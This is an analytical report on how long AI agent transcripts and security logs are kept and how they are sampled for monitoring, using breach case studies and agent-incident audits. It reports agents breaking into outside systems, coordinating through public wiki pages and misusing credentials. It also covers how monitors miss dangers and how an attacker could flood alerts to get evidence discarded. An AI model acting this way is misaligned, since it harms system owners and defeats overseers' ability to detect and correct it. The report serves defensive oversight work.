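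Suppose 100 dangerous events occur, and operators keep good records of 30 of them. Investigators eventually find half of those 30 but only 2% of the other 70, perhaps when someone outside the company notices damage. They would report about 15 events with good records and one or two without. About 90% of the known cases would have good records, compared with 30% of all events.

OpenAI improved its monitors using the behavior it had seen at Hugging Face, so its reviews were more likely to find agents that broke into other systems than agents that misbehaved in ways nobody had thought to look for.

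Some incidents became public through outsiders rather than the developer. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found messages on a German wiki that they attributed to OpenAI's agents. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent left instructions for the others on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or systems that the researchers linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down, although the company had apparently not disclosed the episode.

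Two days later, a second report from Fortune (2026) described similar activity on other sites. Agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July to one of them, a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. At Vanderbilt University, agents requested a single news page tens of thousands of times, and the university's public web statistics showed the requests.

The researchers could find these traces because the agents had left them on public pages. An agent that sent the same messages through a private service, or used a stolen token once on a company's internal server, would have left no public trace.

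## Security breaches: missing logs, expired logs and unread alerts

Most of the records survived in the AI incidents of 2026 that came to light. Outsiders have investigated ordinary security breaches for much longer than AI incidents, and some of their reports describe what the investigators could not establish because a log was missing or had expired.

### The email log that few victims had

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. They got into accounts at 22 organizations and more than 500 personal accounts. Their victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge login tokens. As in the credential example, the mail servers accepted the tokens as genuine and returned no error.

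The State Department noticed the intrusion first, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry. The department paid for a premium license that included MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. Its security staff had used this log to learn which applications normally opened the department's mail, and had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for anything unusual. The alert went off several times on June 16, 2023. The activity could have been normal, and the alert had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

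The staff graded the event as moderate. Eleven days later, Microsoft gave the same intrusion its highest urgency rating. The first grade was understandable, because on June 16 the staff knew only that something odd had opened a few mailboxes, and Microsoft didn't discover the forged tokens until June 26. An early severity label reflects what people know at the time, so an operator who discards moderate findings will discard some severe events that nobody has understood yet.

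Few, if any, of the other victims had bought the log. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later reproduced the hackers' method and concluded that they could not have avoided generating entries in the log. But Microsoft had not collected this MailItemsAccessed data for customers without the license. When Microsoft told the Commerce Department about the intrusion on June 23, it also switched on the detailed logging, which captured only activity from then on. Microsoft first dated the hackers' access to Commerce's data to June 21, and other audit logs later showed access from June 6. British investigators could not check Microsoft's account of earlier activity because the British victims also lacked the log.

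Customers who bought the log still had to analyze it. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organizations did so in detail because of the log's volume, and that smaller ones would struggle to. State Department staff had three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access when they designed their alerts. A customer with the same license but no such alert would have kept the evidence without acting on it.

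Microsoft also had no logs showing how or when the hackers got the key, so it drew up 46 hypotheses, and nine months later it was still investigating them. In September 2023 it published a post with the theory that the key had leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Microsoft soon realized that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the post until March 2024. In the meantime, customers assessed their risk using an explanation that no record supported.

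The board recommended that cloud companies give customers logs of all access to their business data at no extra charge, and keep those logs for at least six months by default.

### Target's unread alerts

The American retailer Target had the opposite problem in 2013, when its security software detected an attack and the company did nothing. Thieves stole the details of 40 million payment cards from its checkout terminals, along with personal information about up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) pieced together this sequence from press reports and expert analyses:

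| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| November 12 | Attackers enter Target's network |
| About November 28 | Antivirus software detects malicious behavior on a server |
| November 30 | Attackers install software for sending out the stolen data, and a detection tool made by FireEye raises alerts |
| December 2 | Attackers install new versions, FireEye raises more alerts, and the data starts to leave |
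| December 12 | The Justice Department tells Target about the breach |
| December 15 | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malicious software |

Target's staff had about two days to act before any card data left the network. FireEye's tool could have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target had not allowed it to. The tool had also identified the outside servers that would receive the data. The alerts had been in Target's logs for twelve days before Target found them. *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (Schneier, 2014) quotes a press account that this happened only after the Justice Department's notice.

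It's less clear why nobody responded. The Senate Commerce Committee notes that the alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and suggests that Target's staff could have taken it for a false alarm if the system raised alarms often. This is plausible, because false alarms quickly outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. But it remains a guess, since the committee's staff had no count of Target's alerts and wrote before Target had finished its forensic examination.

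"Malware.binary" is another broad label, which could describe a nuisance program on an office laptop or a tool for stealing millions of card numbers. State's alert was also ambiguous and sometimes wrong, but the people who received it had designed it and knew what it meant when an unfamiliar application opened a mailbox. Someone who gets a generic alert from a purchased tool has to work out why it matters before deciding whether it's urgent.

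Waiting to investigate an alert until it looks serious has become riskier. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual review by Google's security consultancy of the breaches it investigates, describes criminals who specialize in breaking in and then hand their access to a second group, which may install ransomware. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The break-in often triggers only a minor alert for something like a fake browser update, and Mandiant now advises treating such alerts as high-priority. Following that advice would take a lot of work, since minor alerts are also the most numerous.

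### Why analysts dismiss alarms

In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic studied how security analysts deal with false alarms. They surveyed 20 and interviewed 21 people who worked in security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's alerts. Participants reported very high rates of false alarms, which they had to check by hand.

In many of these alarms, the software correctly detected the behavior it was looking for, but the behavior had a legitimate cause. The researchers call these alarms benign triggers. For example, a large transfer of data at night might set off an alarm and turn out to be a scheduled backup. Analysts often need to know a lot about their own organization to recognize a benign trigger, and much of that knowledge isn't written down.

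The study is small and qualitative, so the 99% in its title shouldn't be read as a measured rate, and it can't show how many attacks analysts wrongly dismiss. Its distinction between errors and benign triggers is still useful for monitoring agents. Suppose a monitor flags every run in which an agent uses an administrator's token. In 99 of 100 flagged runs, the user supplied the token on purpose, and in the other the token was stolen. A more accurate detector of token use wouldn't help, because the monitor already detects token use correctly. It lacks a record of who authorized each use. If the operator instead switches off the flag because it is usually harmless, the monitor will no longer flag the stolen token.

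Language models might reduce the work of checking alerts. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly asked it to explain technical evidence, such as an unfamiliar command, or to help with their writing. They rarely asked it to decide whether an alert was a real threat. This suggests that analysts find the models helpful for understanding alerts, but the study didn't measure whether using the model helped them catch more attacks or close fewer real alerts by mistake.

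Letting a model close alerts by itself would save more time but increase the risk that nobody ever sees its mistakes. An operator could limit that risk by having people review a random sample of the alerts the model closes, though this would mostly reveal common mistakes.

### Intrusions that outlasted the logs

Logs can expire before a breach is discovered. From March 2025, Mandiant investigated intrusions at American law firms, technology companies and other businesses in which attackers used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a hidden program that lets an attacker return to a system). Mandiant attributed the intrusions to groups with suspected links to China. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers had gone undetected for an average of 393 days. In many cases the victim had not kept its logs long enough to cover the whole intrusion, so the evidence of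 how the attackers first got in was gone.

Investigators faced other obstacles besides deletion. The attackers put the backdoor on network equipment and other appliances that can't run ordinary security software and that organizations often leave out of their central logging. Kutscher (2026) adds in *M-Trends 2026* that such devices have little storage, so investigators have few traces to examine. The attackers also used scripts to hide how they had entered. Some of the missing evidence was therefore never recorded, and the attackers may have destroyed some of the rest. Yoder and colleagues don't say how much was missing for each reason.

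Backups sometimes filled the gap. In several cases, investigators found BRICKSTORM in backups that the victim had made before the attackers removed it from the system. Companies make backups to recover from failures, so this was partly luck, but it shows the value of a copy that an intruder hasn't changed.

A victim without logs from the start of an intrusion may not learn how the attackers got in, and then it can't be sure it has closed the gap. Mandiant also warns that an organization without enough logs to show what attackers took may have to assume the worst and disclose a larger theft than actually happened.

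Short log retention can also make intrusions look shorter than they were, because investigators can date them only from the earliest surviving trace. This may have happened in the Microsoft case, where the company dated the start of the email intrusion to May 15, about a month before State noticed it. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the intrusion might have begun earlier, since the standard retention period for the logs was 30 days. The date may still be right, because Microsoft found that the hackers set up the first known part of their attack infrastructure that same day. But when the first sign of an intrusion falls close to the start of the surviving logs, investigators should treat its date as the latest possible start.

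### Choosing a retention period

The median dwell time, the time between an intrusion and its detection, was 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days in 2024. A company that saw only these medians might think 30 days of logs would be plenty.

The full spread of delays suggests otherwise. These shares come from adding up the ranges for 2024 in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025):

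| Retention period | Intrusions that lasted longer before detection |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 54.9% |
| 30 days | 37.3% |
| 6 months | 13.4% |
| 1 year | 7.5% |
| 5 years | 0.5% |

If logs were kept for 30 days, those from the attackers' first day would have expired before detection in more than a third of cases. About half of all intrusions take longer to find than the median. Even a company that kept logs for 22 days, twice the 2024 median, would have lost the beginning of at least 37% of intrusions.

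The median is also unaffected by how long the slowest cases take. If every 2024 intrusion that took more than a year to find had taken ten years, the median would still have been 11 days. The slow cases are often the ones a company would most want to investigate. In 2025 the median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases of North Korean IT workers who had got jobs under false identities. A company that kept logs for 90 days, which Mandiant describes as standard, would have deleted the earliest logs before discovering the intrusion in more than half the cases in each group.

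Attackers who want to be noticed lower the overall median delay. In 2024, 14% of victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers themselves, usually through a ransom note, with a median delay of five days. The median was 26 days when another outside party, such as the police, told the victim. An agent that has misused a token won't send a ransom note, so the espionage figures are probably a better guide to how long its operator might take to find out.

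All of these figures leave out intrusions that nobody has detected, so they understate the true delays. They also cover only organizations that Mandiant investigated. Those organizations may not be typical, and the effect on the figures is hard to guess.

OpenAI found the intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics website after 54 days, which is within the range of 31 days to six months that covered 23.9% of Mandiant's 2024 cases. Logs deleted after 30 days would have been gone by then, while logs kept for 90 days would have remained for another 36. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare read OpenAI's email 84 days after the intrusion, so if the agency kept its server logs for 90 days, they had six days to save the relevant ones.

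Operators therefore have to keep logs long enough for people to detect an event and pass on a warning. They can reduce this problem by suspending deletion as soon as anyone raises a suspicion, before they know whether it is justified.

Operators can also decide how long to keep a record based on what it is about. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud companies keep logs of access to signing keys for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires, and suggests ten years or more for some especially valuable logs. Microsoft's stolen key was seven years old and still worked, so even a fixed period of five years could have been too short. Likewise, if the administrator's token in the credential example works for three years, a record of which agents read it could matter for all three. That record could contain perhaps just the time, the run and an identifier for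 the token, so it would take far less storage than whole transcripts.

### The US federal logging rule

The US government had set much longer retention periods for its own agencies before the Microsoft intrusion. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-21-31 in August 2021, after the SolarWinds espionage campaign showed how little many agencies could see of their own networks. The memorandum requires agencies to keep most kinds of log for 12 months in active storage, where staff can search them quickly, and another 18 months in cheaper cold storage. Agencies need to keep full copies of network traffic, which take up far more space, for only 72 hours.

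The memorandum grades agencies in four tiers:

| Tier | What the agency does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EL0, not effective | Fails to meet the requirements for the most critical logs, or meets only some of them | |
| EL1, basic | Meets them for the most critical logs | August 2022 |
| EL2, intermediate | Also meets them for logs of intermediate importance | February 2023 |
| EL3, advanced | Meets them for logs at every level of importance | August 2023 |

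Keeping logs for 30 months would have covered the 92.5% of 2024 intrusions in Mandiant's figures that were detected within a year, and some of those detected later. Splitting the storage is sensible because investigators rarely need two-year-old logs within seconds.

Few agencies met the deadlines. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had not reached the advanced tier, and 17 of those were still at "not effective". The reasons agencies gave included staff shortages and technical difficulties. A company that copied the 30-month rule for its agents could have the same trouble, because someone has to connect each system to the central store and notice when one stops sending logs.

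A long retention period also doesn't help if the supplier never collects the logs. When hackers read the Commerce Department's email, the rule had been in force for almost two years, but Commerce had no MailItemsAccessed log to keep.

### How agent runs differ from intrusions

An intruder who stays in a network for 393 days keeps producing new records. If the logs go back 90 days, investigators lose the record of the entry but can still study the last three months. The credential run lasts 20 minutes, and its whole record is lost once the operator deletes the transcript. The same retention period can therefore remove more of the evidence of an agent's misconduct than of an intrusion. Defenders also have a new chance to notice a lasting intrusion every day, but a monitor has only one chance to catch a single run unless somebody searches the old transcripts.

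But some agent runs have effects that appear much later. Yoder and colleagues found one copy of BRICKSTORM with a built-in timer that stopped it from contacting its controllers until a date months away. A hijacked agent could similarly add a scheduled task to a server and end its run normally. If the task first caused harm after 60 days, an operator who kept transcripts for 30 days would find the task but not the transcript of the run that created it.

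Companies that use a supplier's agents may also depend on the supplier for records, as the Commerce Department depended on Microsoft. When Commerce asked for the logs behind Microsoft's findings, it received only part of them and could not fully assess the damage. A company could avoid this by specifying in its contract what the supplier logs, how long it keeps the logs, and whether the customer can have a copy.

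Unlike most security logs, agents' transcripts can show why something happened. State Department analysts, for example, had to infer an intrusion from records of which applications had opened which mailboxes.

One of Microsoft's methods would be easy to apply to AI agents. After Microsoft revoked the stolen key, its own systems no longer used it, so any further attempt to sign a token with the key had to come from the hackers. This gave Microsoft a signal with practically no false alarms. An operator who finds an old administrator token in a project's files could likewise revoke it, leave it in place, and set an alert for any attempt to use it. The alert would catch even an agent whose transcript the monitor had scored as harmless, but only if the agent tried that particular token.

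## Surveys of practice and legal rules on keeping records

The breach investigators had only the logs that victims had kept. Anyone estimating how often agents misbehave in general has a similar problem, because people who test agents or report incidents often leave out the details needed.

### Outcomes that agent evaluations merge

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 incident reports and 102 agent evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. The audit tested whether anyone could use them to estimate how the risk of misconduct grows as an agent keeps trying. Such an estimate requires distinguishing four outcomes: the agent finishes the task by permitted means, stops safely (by reporting that the task is impossible or asking a person for help), acts outside its permitted scope, or runs out of attempts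 or time while still trying.

Most of the evaluations merged some of these or left them out:

| Did the evaluation record this separately? | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe stops | 26 | 11 | 64 | 1 |
| Running out of budget, as distinct from failing | 10 | 10 | 79 | 3 |
| Blocked attempts, as distinct from successful ones | 11 | 12 | 79 | 0 |

Of the 64 evaluations in the first row's "No" column, 58 did not record safe stops at all and six counted them as failures.

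In a hypothetical example, two agents each make 1,000 runs at a task that can't be done by permitted means, with up to ten attempts per run. Each agent breaks its restrictions in 40 runs, and the evaluator marks the other 960 as failures. Agent A stopped safely in all 960 of its failed runs, while Agent B was still trying in all of its failed runs when its attempts ran out.

A company then raises the maximum to 100 attempts. Agent A still breaks its limits in 40 runs, because it had already stopped in all the others. If agent B's chance of misconduct stays the same at every attempt, it now faces the original 4% risk ten times and breaks its limits in 1 − 0.96^10, or 34%, of runs, which is about 335 runs. The published results for the two agents were identical, at 4% violations and 96% failures.

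Bouke gives a formula for the extreme case. If an agent with an impossible task has, at each attempt, a constant chance e of breaking its limits and g of stopping safely, the share of runs that eventually end in a violation is e/(e + g). This is 4% for agent A and 100% for agent B, which never stops safely. Calculating this share requires results that record safe stops separately from exhausted budgets.

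Leaving out blocked attempts causes a similar problem. Suppose two agents each cause damage in 4% of runs. The first tries to cause damage in 4% of runs and always succeeds. The second tries in 80%, but the permission system stops it 19 times out of 20. If someone gives both agents an administrator's token, the first may be no more dangerous, but the second could cause damage in up to 80% of runs. Attempts also far outnumbered successes in one evaluation that Bouke cites, where agents attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and carried it out in three.

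Some of this loss is reversible, because evaluators who still have their transcripts could relabel them. Outsiders usually can't do this, since only 20 of the 102 evaluations released full step-by-step records.

Nine of the 22 incident reports also left it unclear whether the agent could have done its task within its permitted scope, and five included nothing about whether it tried to stop. In one incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task with a command that failed because of a misconfiguration, then tried to give up seven more times. Labeling that run "the agent did not stop" would be accurate but very misleading. Most reports of incidents during evaluations also omitted the date of detection, so nobody can calculate typical detection delays for agents as Mandiant does for intrusions.

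The audit's exact counts are somewhat uncertain. A second person answered three questions about every incident without seeing the first person's answers. The two agreed 86% of the time on whether several agents had coordinated, 77% on safe stopping, and only 55% on whether the task was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.74, 0.62 and 0.33. In a sample of 30 evaluations, agreement was 87% on whether safe stops were recorded at all, but 73% to 77% on whether evaluators separated blocked attempts or exhausted budgets, with kappas between 0.31 and 0.47. The figure of 79 in the table is therefore among the less reliable.

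Bouke then rechecked 50 evaluations against the original sources, but the other 52 had only one reader. "No" in the last two rows can also mean that a paper didn't mention the distinction, and the audit questions come from Bouke's own model, so they favour the details that model needs. The general finding still looks solid, because even if every partial or unclear answer counted as a "yes", none of the evaluations with step-by-step records would have met all of the model's conditions.

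### A registry of disclosed incidents

Another way to estimate risk would be to count known incidents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records of agent-related events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates, and merged 115 duplicates.

In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself acted, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm to someone. The registry has no count of the runs in which nothing went wrong, so the 24% is not a failure rate.

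The 24% is also an unstable description of incidents, because it depends on who publishes. Security researchers who find a flaw usually report it before it causes harm. Across the full registry, only five of 285 records from research demonstrations and responsible disclosures involved harm, compared with 179 of 202 records of real-world attacks and accidents. If researchers published 200 more harmless demonstrations next year, the share of all records with harm would fall from 38% to 27% without any agent becoming safer. Kumar and colleagues also found that removing the largest source, an independent research site, raised the 24% to 31%, and removing the ten largest raised it to 40%.

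The overlap between sources can't show how many incidents are missing, either. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging a sample, releasing it, and counting the tagged fish in a second catch, but this works only if the two catches are roughly independent. Kumar and colleagues rule out this kind of estimate from their duplicates because their sources overlap and weren't sampled at random.

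The registry also shows that incident reports contain little information about safeguards. The sources for 390 of the 487 records did not describe how any safeguard had performed, and the news rarely covers safeguards that work. The researchers could not establish the agent's level of tool access for any of these records.

The researchers' employer sells agent-security products. The person who checked the labels could see the original ones, so there are no agreement figures like Bouke's. The registry is still useful for finding kinds of failure that tests leave out. It has 92 accidents without an attacker, while all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a widely used test of agent security, involve an attacker's hidden instructions. An operator who tested a monitor only on InjecAgent would not learn whether it could catch the credential theft.

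### Surveys of organisations

Surveys can cover companies that publish nothing about their AI agents. But the largest recent surveys come from vendors of monitoring software, and they mostly measure opinions.

*AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026), a Help Net Security article, reports on Splunk's survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. Eighty-five percent said it was important to see when a model invents an answer, and 58% said they could reliably catch it. About half said their monitoring tools weren't built to watch AI. Thirty-eight percent said their organization hadn't decided who was responsible for a misbehaving agent, which makes it more likely that nobody will act on alerts.

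A random sample of 2,050 would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. The wording of the questions probably matters more, but the press coverage doesn't include it. Gibson (2026), in *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents*, describes the same 58% as claiming to be effective at having visibility into invented answers. Someone whose dashboard shows a few invented answers might agree with that but not claim to catch them reliably. Neither claim measures the share of invented answers that monitoring catches. A company that has never discovered a missed event may believe that its monitoring works, so planting test events would be a far better check than asking the company.

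Splunk benefits when readers conclude that companies need better monitoring, so the gap between 85% and 58% deserves more skepticism than results that don't help its sales. One such result is that 14% of respondents said they recovered from faults more slowly after introducing agents. Dubie also quotes a Splunk executive's claim that an agent in live use produces four to five times as much monitoring data. The claim fits the general complaints about cost, but Splunk sells software for handling that data.

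Other vendors' surveys call for the same caution. Grafana Labs (2026) gathered 1,363 responses from 76 countries through online outreach and industry events, which probably attract people who already care about monitoring. The company worked with the research firm ETR on a separate survey of 300 decision-makers, *The State of Observability, 2026* (Grafana Labs, 2026). Of those decision-makers, 78% had increased their spending on monitoring in the past year, and 52% were comfortable letting AI fix incidents on its own. ETR also worked on New Relic's survey of 2,575 people, which Young (2026) describes in *Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast*. An outside research firm may improve the sampling, but the sponsor still has an interest in what the survey asks and which answers get the most attention.

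Pogorelec, Gibson and Dubie report results on cost, confidence and priorities. The results don't cover how many days companies keep transcripts, what share of runs they read, or whether they log tool arguments, which an operator would want to know when deciding how to store transcripts.

### How long model providers keep conversations

Many companies run agents on another company's model, so the provider's contract partly determines which records are kept. In late 2025, OpenAI kept most inputs and outputs from its programming interface (API) for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Google kept those from its Gemini API for 55 days. Anthropic normally deleted commercial customers' conversations within 30 days.

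Some customers could get a zero-retention contract, under which the provider doesn't store the content after answering. Hospitals, banks and law firms have obvious reasons to want one. The provider can still run an automatic monitor while the agent works, but it can't search old runs after learning what to look for, the way OpenAI did in the Australian Medicare case. Only the customer could do that, and only if it had kept its own transcripts.

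Providers made exceptions for suspicious content. Anthropic's 2025 terms allowed it to keep conversations flagged for breaking its usage policy for up to two years, and the safety classifiers' scores for up to seven. After two years, an investigator might learn that a conversation had received a high score but have no way to find out why. Anthropic also reserved the right to keep its classifiers' results under zero-retention contracts, so the scores could remain after the content was deleted.

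Providers revise these terms often, and big customers negotiate their own. Anthropic more recently required 30 days' retention for Claude Fable 5, which suggests that providers may become less willing to offer zero retention for their most capable models.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets a legal minimum, but only for "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. Three articles deal with logs:

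- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and help them monitor it after its release.
- Article 19 covers providers. They have to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, as the privacy blog datenschutz-notizen explains. They also have to tell deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs, and give authorities access on request.
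- Article 26 covers deployers. The appliedAI Institute notes that they too must keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the amendments took effect on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That was six days before the duties would have begun for the first group of systems. The law firm Steptoe confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains all three articles:

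| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III), such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I), such as medical devices and lifts | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the late arrival of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had by then published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

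The missing standards matter because Article 12 mostly lists the purposes of logging and, apart from a short list for remote biometric identification, doesn't specify what a log must contain. A regulator could argue that a log without tool arguments doesn't comply because nobody could identify a stolen token from it, while the company could reply that it had recorded every event by tool name and time. It is also unclear whether recording only a sample of runs would meet a company's duties.

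The rules also leave out most of the agents discussed so far. An agent that repairs software releases or compares hotel prices would not usually be high-risk. For the systems the rules do cover, six months is much shorter than the 30 months the US government requires for most of its agencies' logs. It would still have been long enough to cover 86.6% of the intrusions in Mandiant's 2024 figures.

### The privacy case for deletion

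Deleting records can save money and get in the way of safety, but it can also be a legal requirement. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organizations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. These rules are meant to prevent organizations from keeping all personal data in case it proves useful.

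The objection is strong in the case of the imaginary fleet. A year of transcripts would cover 365 million runs, of which about 520 are dangerous. For each dangerous run, the operator would store about 700,000 harmless ones. Many of these would contain details of people's health, money, work or relationships, though almost none of those people did anything to justify storing them.

A large archive is also a target for theft, since a year's archive holds about 12 times as many transcripts as a 30-day one, along with any source code and credentials in them. Security teams can't assume their own systems are safe, either. In July, OpenAI's agents read stored credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

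Courts can demand stored records too. In May 2025, a US judge hearing the copyright case brought by the New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. The obligation to keep new conversations ended that September. The order couldn't bring back anything OpenAI had already erased. This is the best argument for deletion, because it protects people even if the company's promises, owners or legal obligations change.

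Employees also have reason to worry about these records. A coding agent's transcripts show what a developer asked for, which mistakes they made and when they were working, so a manager could use them to judge the developer even if the company collected them to catch a rogue agent. The EU AI Act treats AI systems intended to evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk. Surveillance could also make monitoring worse, since a developer who fears being watched may switch to a personal account that the company doesn't monitor.

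### Ways to keep records with less risk

An operator can restrict access to transcripts instead of deleting them. The monitor could read every transcript, but people could open one only after a flag or as part of a named investigation, and a log would record who opened what. This would do a lot to prevent casual surveillance by managers. But it relies on the company to follow its own rules, and it doesn't protect the records from a court order.

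Encryption protects against someone who steals the storage but not the keys. If each customer's transcripts have their own key, the operator can also erase them, including backup copies, by destroying that key. However, some system must be able to decrypt the transcripts for monitoring, and an intruder who takes over that system can read them too. The customer could hold the key instead, but the operator would then need the customer's permission to search old runs.

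Keeping flagged runs longer than other runs is the most attractive compromise on paper. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs, a year of flagged transcripts would contain about 365,000 harmless runs instead of 365 million, which cuts the personal data by a factor of about 1,000. If the monitor also flags 90% of dangerous runs, nine of the ten that occur each week would be kept.

Unfortunately, later searches are meant to find runs like the tenth. If OpenAI or Anthropic had deleted every transcript that its monitors hadn't flagged at the time, it could easily have lost the records of the incidents it later found by searching old runs. Keeping flagged runs for longer preserves evidence only of dangers that the monitor can already detect.

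An operator could reduce that gap by keeping a few security details about every run after it deletes the text: which credentials the agent used, who had authorized them, and which outside addresses received data. Such a record raises much weaker privacy objections than a full conversation, though a list of credentials and times can still identify an employee. An investigator could find the credential run months later by searching the record for the administrator's token. The record wouldn't show why the agent took the token, or reveal any misconduct that involved neither a credential nor an outside address.

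## Retention and sampling designs compared on one agent fleet

The imaginary fleet's operator has to decide which transcripts to keep, for how long, and who or what will read them. Five possible designs are:

1. Keep a random 1% of runs.
2. Keep only runs that ended in an error or took unusually long.
3. Keep the 1,000 runs a day with the highest risk scores.
4. Keep those 1,000 runs and also a random baseline sample, 1% of all runs whatever they scored.
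5. Keep every run for 90 days, and flagged runs for two years.

The comparison makes the following assumptions. Each run takes up 1 MB, twice the earlier figure to leave room for tool results and other data, and contains 50,000 tokens of text. The first four designs delete everything after 90 days. Five percent of runs end in an error or run slowly, and dangerous runs are no more likely to do so than others. As before, the monitor flags 90% of dangerous runs and 0.1% of harmless ones, so the runs flagged each day are roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores. Under the first two designs, the monitor reads only the runs that the operator keeps. People spend five minutes on each flag.

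### When the monitor recognises the danger

| Design | Dangerous runs kept, of ten a week | Storage | Human review a day | What a later search can cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% random sample | 0.1 on average | 0.9 TB | Under 1 hour | 1% of the last 90 days |
| Errors and slow runs | 0.5 on average | 4.5 TB | 4 hours | Runs that failed or dragged on |
| 1,000 highest-scored | 9 | 0.09 TB | 83 hours | Runs the monitor already suspected |
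| 1,000 highest-scored and 1% random | 9 | 1 TB | 84 hours | Those runs and 1% of the rest |
| Everything for 90 days, flagged runs for two years | 10, then 9 after 90 days | 91 TB | 83 hours | Every run for 90 days, then flagged runs |

Keeping only errors and slow runs gives the poorest results for the storage it uses. It takes five times as much storage as the 1% sample, and its average of 0.5 overstates how well it works, because it drops every run like the credential theft. OpenTelemetry's guide to tail sampling also warns that rules like these can cause sudden jumps in cost. During severe network congestion, for instance, almost every request is slow, so the rule keeps almost everything.

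Keeping the 1,000 highest-scored runs preserves nine of the ten dangerous runs in a tenth of the space that the random sample needs. But unlike a fixed score threshold, a fixed daily number forces the design to discard high-scoring runs when there are too many of them. If one malicious web page hijacked 3,000 agents in a day, the design would keep at most 1,000 of the hijacked runs. An attacker who could start a few thousand alarming but harmless runs could also cause the record of a real theft to be discarded.

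Runs that the monitor fails to score need their own retention rule. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) has monitors rate runs from 1 to 10 and records a 5 whenever a monitor refuses or gives no usable score. That is reasonable in an experiment. In the fleet, a 5 would almost never make the top 1,000, so the operator would delete almost all the unscored runs. It would be safer to keep those runs separately and count them.

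### When the monitor doesn't recognise the danger

A monitor that detects one kind of danger well can miss another. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on runs in which a tool result contained a malicious instruction, counting a run as good if the agent read the instruction and refused it. They measured AUC, the chance that a monitor gives a random bad run a higher score than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.99, and monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52. Judging the content probably didn't help because the same malicious text appeared in both good and bad runs.

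Suppose the fleet's ten dangerous runs a week are now of a kind that the monitor scores as low as ordinary work:

| Design | Dangerous runs kept, of ten a week | Chance of keeping at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% random sample | 0.1 on average | 9.6% |
| Errors and slow runs | 0.5 on average | 40% |
| 1,000 highest-scored | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 highest-scored and 1% random | 0.1 on average | 9.6% |
| Everything for 90 days, flagged runs for two years | 10, then none after 90 days | 100%, then 0% |

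The design that looked efficient now keeps none of the dangerous runs, and the operator would see no sign of this because the list would still fill up with 1,000 runs every day. Keeping errors and slow runs reaches 40% only because it keeps five times as many runs as the 1% sample. A random 5% sample would do equally well without leaving out successful runs.

Adding the random 1% sample helps catch dangers that recur. After ten weeks and 100 dangerous runs, the sample has a 63% chance of having caught at least one. Its chance of catching a theft that happens only once is 1%.

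Keeping a dangerous run also doesn't ensure that anyone notices it. If the monitor missed the danger the first time, it will miss it again in the random sample, so something else has to read the sample. People can't read 10,000 transcripts a day, but a stronger model could, and it might send up to ten a day to human reviewers. Reading those ten accounts for the extra hour of human review in the first table.

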